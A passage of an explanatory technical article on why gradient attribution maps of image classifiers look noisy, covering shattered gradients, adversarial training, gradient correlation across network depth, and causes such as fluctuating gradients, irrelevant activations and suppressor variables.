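# Shattered gradients and adversarial training as a remedy for noisy attribution maps

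## What gradient maps and adversarial perturbations are

An image classifier takes in pixel values and returns a score for each class. The input gradient is the vector of derivatives of one of those scores with respect to each pixel, so it gives the rate at which the score would change if a given pixel changed slightly. A gradient map is this gradient drawn as an image. It is the simplest kind of attribution map, which is any image that shows how much each pixel influences the output. People use such maps to find out, for instance, whether a network that labels a photograph "dog" responds to the dog or to the lawn behind it.

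The gradient map of an ordinarily trained deep network often looks like television static. Networks trained on adversarial perturbations, which are small changes to an image computed to make the network err, tend to give much cleaner maps. Researchers developed this training to resist attacks, so the cleaner maps were a surprise, and researchers still disagree about how much to trust them.

### From derivatives to a picture

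Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, set out the basic recipe. They began with a linear model, where the score of class $c$ for an image $I$ is $S_c(I) = w_c^T I + b_c$. There the size of each weight tells how much its pixel matters. A deep network is far from linear, but close to a given image $I_0$ a linear function approximates it, and the weights of that function are the derivatives:

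$$S_c(I) \approx w^T I + b, \qquad w = \left.\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial I}\right|_{I_0}$$

A single pass of backpropagation, which applies the chain rule layer by layer from the output back to the pixels, computes all of $w$. A colour image has three derivatives per pixel, one for each channel. Simonyan and colleagues took the absolute value of each and kept the largest, which leaves one number per pixel. Where that number is high, a small change to the pixel changes the score a lot.

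Taking the absolute value of the gradient discards its sign, so a pixel whose brightening would count against the class looks the same as one whose brightening would favour it. McClure, Moraczewski and colleagues (2020), in *Improving the Interpretability of fMRI Decoding using Deep Neural Networks*, want to keep the negative values, because activity in a brain region associated with another task is evidence against the task in question.

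The early maps were rough but informative. Simonyan and colleagues used them to locate objects in the 2013 ImageNet challenge, with a network trained only on class labels. Their error rate was 46.4%, compared with 29.9% for the winner, which was trained on object positions. Their published maps were already slightly smoothed, because each was the average of ten maps from cropped and reflected copies of the image.

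### Score, probability or loss

"The gradient" can mean the derivative of three different outputs. The raw class score $S_c$, also called the logit, is what Simonyan and colleagues used. The softmax function turns all the scores into probabilities, $p_c = e^{S_c} / \sum_k e^{S_k}$, and McClure and colleagues differentiate those. The loss, the penalty that training tries to reduce, is usually $L = -\log p_y$, where $y$ is the correct class. A little calculus relates them:

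$$\nabla p_c = p_c\Big(\nabla S_c - \sum_k p_k \nabla S_k\Big), \qquad \nabla L = -\frac{\nabla p_y}{p_y}$$

For the correct class, the probability gradient and the loss gradient differ only by a negative factor, so they give the same picture once we take absolute values and rescale. The score gradient differs from both because it lacks the subtracted term, which is the average gradient over all the classes. A pixel that raises the score of every class by the same amount will therefore be bright in a score map but black in a probability map, because it does nothing to tell the classes apart.

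When Simonyan and colleagues generated images to typify a class, they preferred the raw score because a class's probability can rise merely because the scores of other classes fall. That is a reason to choose the probability for a class-discriminative map, which highlights what separates one class from the others. Either choice is valid, but maps of different outputs show different things, so comparing them across papers takes care.

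### Why the gradient jumps

Most of these networks use the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. For any given image, some of these units are on and the rest are off. As long as that pattern holds, each layer only multiplies by and adds fixed numbers, so the whole network is a linear function plus a constant, and its gradient does not change. The input space is therefore divided into regions, each with its own fixed gradient. At a border between regions, a unit switches on or off, and the gradient generally jumps, although the output stays continuous.

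*Robust Explainability* (Nielsen, Dera and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the jump with a one-unit example, $f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x)$. As $x$ goes from 0.99 to 1.01, the output rises only from 0.99 to 1, but the slope drops from 1 to 0. Judged by the gradient, the input has gone from mattering fully to not mattering.

In a deep network such borders can lie very close together. In *The Shattered Gradients Problem*, Balduzzi, Frean and colleagues (2017) built toy networks that map one number to one number, with 200 ReLUs in each layer, and computed the derivative at 256 evenly spaced inputs. With one hidden layer, the derivative changed gradually from one input to the next. With 24 layers, it resembled white noise, so its value at one input was almost useless for predicting its value at the next. They called such gradients shattered, and proved that in plain feedforward networks the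 correlation between gradients at different inputs shrinks exponentially with depth. Their analysis covers networks before any training, and they expected training to reduce the effect. They wanted to explain why very deep networks are hard to train, and did not study attribution maps.

### Adversarial perturbations and how to measure them

Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, define an adversarial perturbation as the smallest change $r$ that alters the predicted class $\hat{k}$:

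$$\min_r \|r\| \quad \text{subject to} \quad \hat{k}(x + r) \neq \hat{k}(x)$$

A minimal-norm perturbation is the smallest change to an image that changes a classifier's prediction. For the image classifier GoogLeNet, its average length has been estimated at about 0.2% of the image vector's length, far too little for a person to notice.

"Smallest" depends on the norm, the rule for measuring size. The $\ell_2$ norm is Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of squared pixel changes. The $\ell_\infty$ norm is the largest change to any single pixel. Each norm has a dual norm. For a linear function, the dual norm of the gradient is the most that a perturbation of size one can change the function's output. The dual of $\ell_2$ is $\ell_2$ itself, and the dual of $\ell_\infty$ is $\ell_1$, the sum of absolute values.

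A classifier of two-pixel images illustrates all of this. Let the class $y$ be $+1$ or $-1$, and let $n$ be random noise. The first pixel is the class plus noise, $x_1 = y + 2n$, and the second is only noise, $x_2 = n$. The score $f = x_1 - 2x_2$ cancels the noise and equals $y$, so its sign always gives the correct class. Its gradient is $(1, -2)$ everywhere. An image of the positive class has $f = 1$, so an attacker must lower $f$ to 0 to reach the boundary between the classes.

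| Norm | Most that size one can change $f$ | Smallest perturbation reaching $f = 0$ | Its size |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\ell_\infty$ | $1 + 2 = 3$ | $(-1/3, +1/3)$ | 0.33 |
| $\ell_2$ | $\sqrt{1 + 4} \approx 2.24$ | $(-0.2, +0.4)$ | 0.45 |

In both rows, the size of the perturbation is the score divided by the dual norm of the gradient. The $\ell_\infty$ attacker moves both pixels equally, since only the largest change counts, while the $\ell_2$ attacker moves the second pixel twice as far because the gradient there is twice as steep. For a given score, an attacker needs a smaller perturbation when the dual norm of the gradient is larger, so training that makes attacks harder can be expected to change the gradient, and hence the gradient map.

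The other common approach fixes a perturbation budget $\epsilon$ in advance and looks for the most harmful change within it. With an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 0.1, the attacker of the two-pixel classifier can lower $f$ only to 0.7, so the prediction does not change. With a budget of 0.5, $f$ falls to $-0.5$, well past the boundary. Because the size limit is the same for every image, a fixed-budget perturbation may stop short of the boundary or go past it, whereas a minimal-norm perturbation is only as large as it needs to be to reach the boundary.

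### Training on perturbed images

Adversarial training puts such perturbations into the training data and keeps the correct labels. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave it its standard form, a minimum over a maximum:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\| \le \epsilon} L(\theta, x + \delta, y)\Big]$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the network's weights and $\mathbb{E}$ for the average over images and labels. The inner maximisation is the attack, which finds the perturbation $\delta$ within the budget that raises the loss most. The outer minimisation is the training, which adjusts the weights to keep even this worst-case loss low. In practice the two alternate: each batch of images is attacked afresh, then used for an ordinary training step. A model trained this way is called robust, and one trained only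 on clean images is called standard.

The formula uses a fixed perturbation budget. Training on minimal-norm perturbations replaces the inner step with a search for the nearest class boundary, so an image close to the boundary gets a small change and one far away gets a large one. Findings about one procedure may not carry over to the other, and most of the published evidence on attribution maps comes from training with a fixed budget.

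In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) found the cleaner maps using fixed perturbation budgets. They trained standard and robust networks on handwritten digits (MNIST), small colour photographs (CIFAR-10) and a reduced version of ImageNet, then plotted the gradient of the loss for each. For CIFAR-10 the $\ell_\infty$ budget was 4/255, or four steps on the usual 256-level brightness scale. The standard networks' gradients had no pattern a person could see, while the robust networks' gradients followed edges and other visible features of the object. The only processing was to clip extreme values and rescale for display.

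Tsipras and colleagues' explanation is that people ignore perturbations this small, so a network that has learned to ignore them too will rely on features closer to the ones people use. This is plausible, but their plots do not test it, and they called the experiments "only exploratory". They also credited Ross and Doshi-Velez with finding, in the same year, that penalising the input gradient directly during training also gave more readable gradients.

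They also moved images along the loss gradient much further than any training perturbation, to an $\ell_2$ distance of 40 on the reduced ImageNet, where the training budget was 1. With robust networks, the image often came to look like a member of another class, while with standard networks it looked like the original with noise added. Robust gradients therefore seem to contain information about the classes, as well as having cleaner lines.

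### Two meanings of "shattered gradients"

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, use "shattered gradients" in a different sense, to mean gradients that a defence against attacks has made nonexistent or incorrect. A defence might, for example, pass the image through a step that has no derivative. Attacks that rely on gradients then fail, so the network appears secure even though the adversarial examples still exist. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner examined nine defences from one 2018 conference and found that seven relied on this or a related way of spoiling gradients. They broke six of the seven completely and the other partly. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) repeats their definition, so readers with a security background will probably know the term in this sense.

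The sense relevant to attribution maps is that of Balduzzi and colleagues, in which the gradient is correct but changes too fast from one input to the next. Confusing the two senses leads to odd conclusions, such as that adversarial training must cause shattering because it is a defence. Athalye and colleagues examined adversarial training and concluded that it does not obfuscate gradients.

Even in the literature on maps, the meaning of "shattered gradients" has changed. Munroe, da Silva and colleagues (2024), in *Applications of interpretable deep learning in neuroimaging*, attribute noisy maps to shattered gradients, which they describe as similar pixel values having very different derivatives. That is variation across the pixels of one image, whereas Balduzzi and colleagues measured variation across inputs. The two may well occur together in deep networks, but they don't have to. The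 two-pixel classifier has the same gradient for every input, so its gradients are not shattered in Balduzzi and colleagues' sense, yet its map still gives the noise pixel twice the score of the pixel that carries the class.

### Three questions to ask of a map

A map's visual clarity is the easiest thing to judge and the most likely to mislead. Nielsen and colleagues warn that visual inspection may be an unreliable test of an explanation. Some popular methods multiply the gradient by the image, which gives crisp outlines. But McClure and colleagues point to earlier experiments in which such maps stayed much the same when random weights replaced the trained ones, because the outlines came from the image.

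A map is called faithful, or said to have fidelity, if it shows what the model uses. This is usually checked with a removal test, in which researchers delete the pixels the map ranks highest and see whether the prediction gets worse. A map can pass this test and still look like static if the model depends on scattered pixels that mean nothing to a person.

A gradient map can be faithful to the model without showing what truly defines the class. The two-pixel classifier's map is entirely faithful, because the model does use the second pixel, and more heavily than the first. Yet that pixel alone holds no information about the class, so a person who read the map as a guide to the world rather than to the model would pick the wrong pixel. Checking whether a map shows the defining features requires knowing those features independently, which is rarely possible for photographs. McClure and colleagues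 therefore built artificial "brain images" in which they placed the class-specific regions themselves.

The answers can also differ in practice. Munroe and colleagues describe a network that learned to recognise mental tasks from brain scans while training on the smallest adversarial noise that would cause a misclassification. This is one of the few cases close to using minimal-norm perturbations. The network's gradient maps separated the classes better than maps from three other methods, but they correlated only weakly with the features specific to each class.

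## Measuring how quickly gradients change across inputs

A gradient map shows the gradient at only one image, so we cannot tell from a noisy map whether the gradient is shattered. We need gradients at two or more inputs and a measure of how well they agree. The clearest results come from very small, untrained networks, but much the same method works on a trained classifier.

### A network with a single input

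The rate at which gradients change is awkward to measure across images, because images have thousands of pixels and no natural order. The untrained toy networks of Balduzzi and colleagues avoid both problems by mapping a single number $x$ to a single number $f(x)$. The 256 inputs ran from $-2$ to $2$, spaced about 0.016 apart.

Balduzzi and colleagues took the autocorrelation of the list of derivatives at these points, which is the correlation between the list and a copy of itself shifted by one place, two places and so on. With one hidden layer, it falls slowly as the shift grows. Brown noise, the track of a random walk, behaves the same way, and the formula for the derivative explains why. If unit $i$ switches on once $x$ passes $b_i$, and $w_i$ is the weight on its output, then

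$$\frac{df}{dx} = \sum_{i:\, x > b_i} w_i$$

As $x$ increases, each unit that switches on adds one more random weight to the sum. The sums at two neighbouring points share nearly all their terms, so the derivatives there are nearly equal.

The autocorrelation of a 24-layer network's gradients drops to about zero at the first shifts, as it does for white noise. A 50-layer residual network, in which each layer adds its output to its input, falls between a shallow network and the 24-layer one.

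### Counting the paths two inputs share

Balduzzi and colleagues explain the effect of depth by counting paths. A path runs from a hidden unit to the output through one unit in each layer between them, and its weight is the product of the connection weights along it. The derivative of the output with respect to the hidden unit is the sum of the weights of the active paths, those on which every unit is on.

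Suppose a network has $L$ layers of $N$ units, and each weight is drawn independently with mean zero and variance $2/N$, a common choice for ReLU networks. Two different paths then have uncorrelated weights, because they differ in at least one random factor with mean zero. Each path's weight has variance $(2/N)^L$, so the covariance between the gradients at two inputs is the number of paths active for both, times $(2/N)^L$.

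The count needs an assumption about which units are on. Balduzzi and colleagues call two inputs typical if each activates half the units in every layer and a quarter of the units are active for both, as would happen if coin flips decided. One input then has $(N/2)^L$ active paths, and the two inputs share $(N/4)^L$:

$$\text{variance} = \left(\frac{N}{2}\right)^L\left(\frac{2}{N}\right)^L = 1, \qquad \text{covariance} = \left(\frac{N}{4}\right)^L\left(\frac{2}{N}\right)^L = \frac{1}{2^L}$$

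Since the variance is 1, the correlation is also $1/2^L$. For example, with four units in each of two layers, each input has four active paths and the two inputs share one, so the correlation is 1/4. At $L = 10$ it is about 0.001.

Typical pairs of inputs are unrelated, however, and the concern about attribution maps involves images that look the same. The same count can be adapted to these images. If a fraction $q$ of the units active for one input are also active for the other, the correlation becomes $q^L$. With $q = 0.99$, it is 0.90 after 10 layers and 0.61 after 50. With $q = 0.9$, it is 0.35 after 10 layers and 0.005 after 50. Depth therefore compounds even small differences in which units are active, but how quickly the gradients decorrelate depends on how close the inputs are. *Better NTK Conditioning* (2023) reports a similar effect for gradients with respect to the weights. In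 untrained ReLU networks, inputs less than 60 degrees apart have gradients that are further apart than the inputs themselves, and the gap widens with depth.

The coin-flip assumption also depends on the architecture. In networks with 100 units per layer, Balduzzi and colleagues found that it held on average with batch normalisation, which rescales each unit's input to mean zero and variance one over a batch of data. Without batch normalisation, the share of units active for both inputs rose with depth, and by layer 50 each unit was either on for every input or off for every input. Consistent with this, *Depth Degeneracy in Neural Networks* (2023) shows that the angle between any two inputs shrinks towards zero as they pass through an untrained, fully connected ReLU network. Nearly parallel inputs switch on nearly the same units, so $q$ approaches 1 in the later layers and the correlation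 should fall more slowly than $1/2^L$. The exponential rate is therefore best taken as a result for plain networks with batch normalisation.

### Skip connections and batch normalisation

In a residual network the signal can pass through a layer's units or go round them along a skip connection. The version that Balduzzi and colleagues analyse is

$$x_l = x_{l-1} + \beta\, W^l \,\mathrm{ReLU}(\mathrm{BN}(x_{l-1}))$$

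where BN stands for batch normalisation and $\beta$ scales down what the layer adds.

Without batch normalisation and with $\beta = 1$, the skip connection contributes 1 to both the variance and the covariance, because it has no unit that can switch off. The route through the units contributes 1 to the variance but only 1/2 to the covariance, as in a plain network. Over $L$ layers the variance is $2^L$ and the covariance is $(3/2)^L$, so the correlation is $(3/4)^L$. At $L = 10$ the correlation is 0.056, about 58 times that of a plain network, but it still shrinks exponentially with depth. Halving the variance at every layer stops it from exploding but does not change the correlation.

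Batch normalisation changes the rate. The signal on the skip connection keeps growing as layers add to it, while batch normalisation brings the input to each layer's units back to variance one. Each new layer is therefore a smaller part of the total. Layer $l$ adds the fraction $r_l = \beta^2 / (\beta^2(l-1) + 1)$ to the variance so far, and half that fraction to the covariance, so the correlation is

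$$\prod_{l=1}^{L-1} \frac{1 + r_l/2}{1 + r_l} \;\sim\; \frac{1}{\beta\sqrt{L}}$$

For a 100-layer residual network, Balduzzi and colleagues report a correlation of 0.7 at $\beta = 0.1$ and 0.1 at $\beta = 1$. The approximation on the right gives 1 at $\beta = 0.1$, which would mean no shattering, and 0.1 at $\beta = 1$. The exact product gives 0.71 and 0.11, so the reported figures are correct and the approximation is wrong at $\beta = 0.1$. It holds only when $\beta^2 L$ is much larger than 1, and at $\beta = 0.1$ that quantity is exactly 1. For shallower networks with the same $\beta$, it gives impossible correlations above 1. A safer approximation is $1/\sqrt{\beta^2(L-1)+1}$, which gives 0.71 and 0.10.

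| Untrained network | Correlation at $L = 10$ | Correlation at $L = 100$ |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0.001 | $8 \times 10^{-31}$ |
| Residual, no batch normalisation | 0.056 | $3 \times 10^{-13}$ |
| Residual, batch normalisation, $\beta = 1$ | 0.35 | 0.11 |
| Residual, batch normalisation, $\beta = 0.1$ | 0.96 | 0.71 |

Batch normalisation thus has opposite effects in the two architectures. In a plain network it keeps units from being always on or always off, which makes better use of them but means that two inputs share fewer active paths. In a residual network it limits how much each layer can disturb the gradient. A small $\beta$ limits this further, but each layer then does less.

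Balduzzi and colleagues also measured the effective rank of batches of input gradients in convolutional networks with 2 to 50 layers, using photographs from CIFAR-10 as inputs. Effective rank is low when the gradients mostly point the same way and high when they point in many different directions. As depth increased, it approached the effective rank of pure noise much faster in plain networks than in residual ones. Of their experiments, this is the closest to attribution maps, because it uses gradients with respect to the pixels of real images.

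### Starting from a linear network

A linear network has the same gradient everywhere, so its gradients cannot shatter. Balduzzi and colleagues used this to test whether shattering is what makes deep networks hard to train. In their "looks linear" initialisation, each ReLU comes as a pair, one receiving $x$ and the other $-x$, and the two start with opposite weights:

$$W\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x) - W\,\mathrm{ReLU}(-x) = Wx$$

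The network begins as a linear function and becomes nonlinear once training moves the two sets of weights apart. On CIFAR-10, plain networks with this initialisation trained about as well as residual networks at depths up to 198 layers. An ordinary plain ReLU network with 198 layers ended up less accurate than a linear classifier, which reached 40%.

This experiment is good evidence that shattering at the start of training does harm. However, it measured accuracy, and a network that starts out linear may still have erratic gradients by the end of training, so the result is not evidence about attribution maps.

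### Limits of the theorems

The theorems describe untrained networks, but people draw attribution maps for trained ones. Balduzzi and colleagues expected training to reduce shattering but did not test this.

The theorems also concern gradients at hidden units, because those determine the weight updates. The path count still holds for input gradients if we treat each pixel as a unit in layer zero, as long as the two images are typical in every later layer.

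A more practical obstacle is that the correlation in the theorems is an average over random draws of the weights, with the two inputs held fixed. A trained network has only one set of weights, so we have to average over inputs instead.

### A procedure for trained networks

Work on attribution often takes it as given that the gradients of trained networks fluctuate. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) gives sharp local fluctuations as the reason for smoothing its maps, while conceding that the noise might encode real features of the model. *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026) derives, for a single-layer model, that maps change sharply where the gradient does. How sharply it changes in a particular network is something one can measure. Let $S_c$ be the score of the class predicted for image $x$, and $u$ a direction of length one. The quantity to plot against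 the step length $t$ is

$$A(t) = \mathbb{E}_{x,u}\Big[\cos\big(\nabla S_c(x),\; \nabla S_c(x + tu)\big)\Big]$$

The cosine is 1 when the two gradients point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular. The two-pixel classifier has gradient $(1, -2)$ everywhere, so its cosine is 1 at every step length. If a ReLU on the second pixel switched off during the step and left a gradient of $(1, 0)$, the cosine would fall to $1/\sqrt{5}$, or about 0.45.

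1. Fix the output. Keep the class predicted at $x$ even if the prediction changes at $x + tu$, since otherwise the cosine compares the gradients of two different scores.
2. Take several hundred images and, for each, several random directions. Add the direction of the gradient itself, because random and adversarial directions can give different answers. *SORA* (2026) tracks both during adversarial training and finds that the gap between them can disappear when training fails.
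3. Start with very short steps and double the length until it reaches the distance between two ordinary images. For scale, random noise of up to 8/255 per pixel value moves a CIFAR-10 image by an $\ell_2$ distance of about 1.
4. Compute the cosine between gradients at unrelated images for the same class $c$. A network can have a component of the gradient that is common to all images, and the curve will level off there instead of at zero.
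5. Repeat everything on untrained copies of the network with several sets of random weights. If the network uses batch normalisation, first run images through each copy so that the layers have realistic averages to normalise with. With the default values the normalisation does almost nothing, and the copy behaves like a different architecture.

The range of step lengths matters because a step that stays inside one linear region gives a cosine of exactly 1, which provides no information about shattering. Goh, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding Integrated Gradients with SmoothTaylor for Deep Neural Network Attribution*, make the same point about smoothing and add that the size of the region varies between images. They averaged maps over 100 noisy copies of each image and found that very weak noise produced maps that did worse in a removal test, which they attributed to copies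 that never left the region. But their method multiplies each gradient by the random displacement, and inside a single region those products average out towards zero. Weak noise would therefore have worsened their maps even in a network without shattering, so the cosine is the more direct way to measure how far one has to step to leave the region.

Published maps usually show absolute values, so it makes sense to compare those as well. Cosine similarity is misleading here because absolute values are never negative, so even two maps of unrelated Gaussian noise have a cosine of about 0.64. The correlation coefficient, which subtracts each map's mean first, is about zero for the same maps.

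If the trained network's curve falls to its floor within a step too small to see, the attribution map for any one image is close to arbitrary, since a nearly identical image would have produced a different map. If the curve stays high over such steps and the map still looks noisy, the noise has some other cause.

### Measurements on trained networks

Few measurements of this kind exist for trained networks, even from 2025 and 2026. Most come from research on resistance to adversarial attacks and typically use a single step length, although a curve across a range of step lengths would be more useful.

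The closest measure is gradient alignment, from *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (Andriushchenko and Flammarion, 2020). It is the average cosine between the loss gradient at $x$ and at $x$ plus uniform random noise within the perturbation budget. For an 18-layer residual network on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255, it was 0.85 before training. The paper also proves that in a very wide, untrained network with one convolutional layer, the alignment cannot fall below 0.5, however strong the noise. This is the earlier path count with $L = 1$, because at least half of the units that were on stay on.

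Training seems to have increased shattering in one experiment, contrary to what Balduzzi and colleagues expected. In *Fast Adversarial Training with Noise Augmentation*, Niu, Zhang and colleagues (2022) tracked the same cosine during standard training of an 18-layer residual network on CIFAR-10, and it fell as training went on. Adding random noise to the training images kept it considerably higher throughout.

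I would not call the expectation refuted, however, — 

because the two cases differ. A deep plain network starts with a correlation near zero and can hardly go lower, whereas this residual network started at 0.85. The choice of output may also play a part. The gradient of the loss is a mixture of the gradients of all the class scores, weighted by the predicted probabilities, so it can turn when the probabilities shift even if no single score's gradient does. Repeating the measurement with raw scores would settle that. *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns* (2019) offers a further clue: the number of linear regions during and after training was typically close to the number at the start. Training does not seem to clear away the borders at which the gradient jumps, though it could still change the size of the jumps.

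The sharpest recorded change occurred when Andriushchenko and Flammarion adversarially trained the same kind of network with a fixed limit on perturbation size, using an attack that takes a single step along the sign of the gradient. Around epoch 23, gradient alignment fell from 0.95 to 0.05 within one epoch, and accuracy against a stronger, multi-step attack fell from 40.1% to zero. When they trained on a multi-step attack, alignment declined only gradually.

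The same collapse occurred in a network with a single convolutional layer and four filters, so gradients can shatter even in shallow networks. One filter had become an edge detector that amplified pixel noise, so even faint noise switched on many ReLUs. When Andriushchenko and Flammarion set that filter to zero, the alignment rose from 0.08 to 0.71.

A related measure for larger networks, the local linearity error, captures how far a model's response to small input changes departs from a straight line. *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients* (2024) reports an average error over 10,000 ImageNet images of 0.0036 for a standard model and 0.000008 for one trained adversarially with a fixed budget. Some of this difference may come from the robust model responding less to small changes. An error measured in units of the output shrinks with the response, even if the gradient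 turns just as quickly. The cosine does not have this problem.

Cosine results for robust models are less uniform. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026) compares successive input gradients along the path of a multi-step attack. At the first step, the mean cosine was 0.76 for a model trained with a budget of 0.1 but only 0.20 for one trained with a budget of 0.2, and the cosine varied widely between images for both models. The attacker chooses the direction of these steps, so the results are of little use for predicting the effect of random noise, but they are evidence against assuming that a larger training budget always gives a steadier gradient.

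## Finding out why a trained network's map is noisy

A low cosine between the gradients at two nearly identical images shows that a network's gradient fluctuates, but not that the fluctuation caused the noise in the gradient map. Several other mechanisms also produce noise, one of them even in a linear model, whose gradient is the same for every input. The cause matters because averaging the gradients of several similar images removes only some kinds of noise. Other kinds are part of the model itself, and removing them requires training a different model.

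Kim, Seo and colleagues (2019) objected in *Why are Saliency Maps Noisy?* that many attribution methods were based on explanations of the noise that nobody had rigorously verified. We can set aside one common explanation, saturation, which leaves six others. A class score can level off once a feature is clearly present, so a feature that decided the prediction may have a small derivative. That would make important pixels too dark, but it would not make unimportant ones bright.

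### Gradients that fluctuate between nearby images

Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, moved an image in small steps along a straight line towards a copy of itself with faint Gaussian noise (standard deviation 0.01). The two ends looked the same to a person, and the network classified every image in between correctly. Yet the derivatives for the red, green and blue values of a single pixel changed a great deal along the way, even as a fraction of the largest derivative in the gradient. Their remedy, SmoothGrad, averages the gradient maps $M_c$ of $n$ noisy copies of the image:

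$$\hat{M}_c(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} M_c(x + \epsilon_i), \qquad \epsilon_i \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2)$$

With Inception v3, an ImageNet classifier, the best-looking maps came from noise of 10% to 20% of the pixel range. Using more than 50 copies made little visible difference.

A score that depends on one pixel shows how averaging works. Let $f(x) = x + 0.01\sin(500x)$, with $x$ between 0 and 1. The ripple never changes the score by more than 0.01, but the derivative is $1 + 5\cos(500x)$, which swings between $-4$ and 6. Averaging the derivative over Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ multiplies the swing by $e^{-(500\sigma)^2/2}$. At $\sigma = 0.01$, the average is almost exactly 1, the slope without the ripple. At $\sigma = 0.001$, the factor is 0.88, so the map would stay nearly as noisy.

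Mehrpanah, Englesson and Azizpour (2025) generalise this in *On Spectral Properties of Gradient-based Explanation Methods* by breaking the score down into waves that describe how it rises and falls as pixel values change. Taking the gradient multiplies each wave by its frequency, which amplifies the high-frequency waves, and averaging over noise damps them again. Together the two operations let through a band of frequencies whose position depends on the noise level $\sigma$. Maps made at different noise levels can therefore mark different pixels as important, and someone who adjusts $\sigma$ until the map looks right may simply be choosing which pixels it marks.

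Mehrpanah and colleagues recommend a variant that averages squared gradients and claim that it gives the same damping, but the ripple is a counterexample. At $\sigma = 0.01$ the mean squared derivative is 13.5, of which the underlying slope contributes only 1, because squares cannot cancel. To remove fluctuations, one has to average the signed gradients before taking absolute values.

The averaged gradient is also the exact gradient of another function, the class score averaged over noisy copies of the image. A SmoothGrad map is therefore faithful to a smoothed version of the model, which may or may not closely resemble the original. *DAVE* (2026) uses the same identity for vision transformers, but it averages a linear transformation extracted from the network instead of the raw gradient.

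Smilkov and colleagues called their explanation a conjecture, and their evidence is incomplete. The noise that gave the best maps was at least ten times stronger than the noise in their plot of the fluctuating derivatives. Averaging over such a wide neighbourhood might clean up a map for reasons other than the one they proposed. They suggested, for example, that random noise may affect some textures more than others.

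A stricter test would use noise too faint to see. It would add the weakest noise that brings the cosine between gradients well below 1 to a few hundred copies of the input, then average their signed gradients. If each gradient is the sum of a part common to all copies and a part that is independent across copies, averaging 200 copies shrinks the independent part by a factor of $\sqrt{200}$, or about 14. If the averaged map is still noisy, gradient fluctuation under invisible changes to the input is not the main cause.

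### Irrelevant activations that pass through the ReLUs

Kim and colleagues propose instead that networks fail to filter out irrelevant features on the way from image to score. A ReLU passes on any positive number, whether or not it helps to decide the class. If a stretch of empty background produces positive values in every layer, the gradient can pass back through those ReLUs to the background pixels, where it will generally not be zero. In the examples they traced, irrelevant features had fairly small gradients in the upper layers, but the gradients grew with each multiplication on the way back to the pixels.

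To test this, Kim and colleagues outlined the objects in 100 CIFAR-10 images and switched off activations inside the network in random order, either on the object or on the background. The gap between the correct class's score and the highest score among the other classes shrank more when they switched off activations on the object. Yet the network's filters seemed to respond to object and background about equally often. They judged how often the filters responded by eye and left the counting to later work.

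They also replaced a corner of every CIFAR-10 training image with a 10-by-10 patch of random pixels. A network trained on these images was about as accurate as before, but its gradient maps were not dark in the patch, although the patch held no information about the class. SmoothGrad maps still gave the patch a substantial score, so averaging did not solve the problem.

One weakness of the patch experiment is that Kim and colleagues used the same patch in every image, at least in the version where they measured the scores. Pixels that never change cannot interfere with classification, so there was little pressure during training to suppress the weights attached to them. Using a new random patch for each image would be a harder test, because any response to the patch would add noise to the score.

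Their remedy, Rectified Gradient or RectGrad, blocks the gradient at every unit where the activation times the incoming gradient falls below a threshold. They compared maps by deleting the pixels each map ranked lowest, retraining the network on the rest, and measuring the error over deletions of 10% to 90% of the pixels. The error was about 0.44 for the plain gradient, SmoothGrad and a random ranking, and 0.34 for RectGrad. RectGrad also multiplies its result by the image. That step alone lowered the plain gradient's error to 0.42, so the thresholding probably accounts for most of the gain.

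That result is striking as a demonstration that RectGrad can find dispensable pixels, but it is weaker evidence about the cause of the noise. The plain gradient correctly measures the score's sensitivity to tiny changes, including changes in the background, while RectGrad measures something different. One can test whether irrelevant activations cause the noise in a particular network by tracing the units that carry the gradient to the noisy pixels, switching those units off and measuring accuracy on a test set. If accuracy holds, the activations were irrelevant. Otherwise the network was using them, and the noise has one of the causes below.

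### Weights that cancel correlated noise

A pixel can be useful to a classifier without containing any information about the class. *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (Haufe et al., 2013) gives the example of two sensors on the head. One picks up a brain signal mixed with a strong heartbeat, and the other picks up only the heartbeat. Subtracting the second from the first recovers the brain signal, so the best linear classifier gives both sensors equally large weights. Haufe and colleagues warn that a surgeon who relied on such weights could cut in the wrong place.

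Statisticians call the second sensor a suppressor variable. The two-pixel classifier also uses one, and a slightly more realistic version of the example allows exact calculation. Let the mean image be $(1, 0)$ for the positive class and $(-1, 0)$ for the negative class. Within each class, both pixels have Gaussian noise with variance 1 and covariance 0.8. The classifier could cancel the noise completely in the first version, where it was perfectly correlated, but can cancel only part of it here. *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues, 2023) analyses this kind of problem in general.

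For two Gaussian classes with the same covariance matrix $\Sigma$, the most accurate classifier is linear, with weights proportional to $\Sigma^{-1}\mu$, where $\mu$ is the mean of the positive class:

$$w \propto \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.8 \\ 0.8 & 1 \end{pmatrix}^{-1}\begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix} = \frac{1}{0.36}\begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ -0.8 \end{pmatrix}$$

The score is therefore $f = x_1 - 0.8x_2$. For the positive class, its mean is 1 and its variance is $1 - 2(0.8)(0.8) + 0.64 = 0.36$, so its standard deviation is 0.6. The score has the right sign with probability $\Phi(1/0.6)$, or 95.2%, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. Using only the first pixel gives a score with a standard deviation of 1 and an accuracy of $\Phi(1)$, or 84.1%, while using only the second gives an accuracy of 50%.

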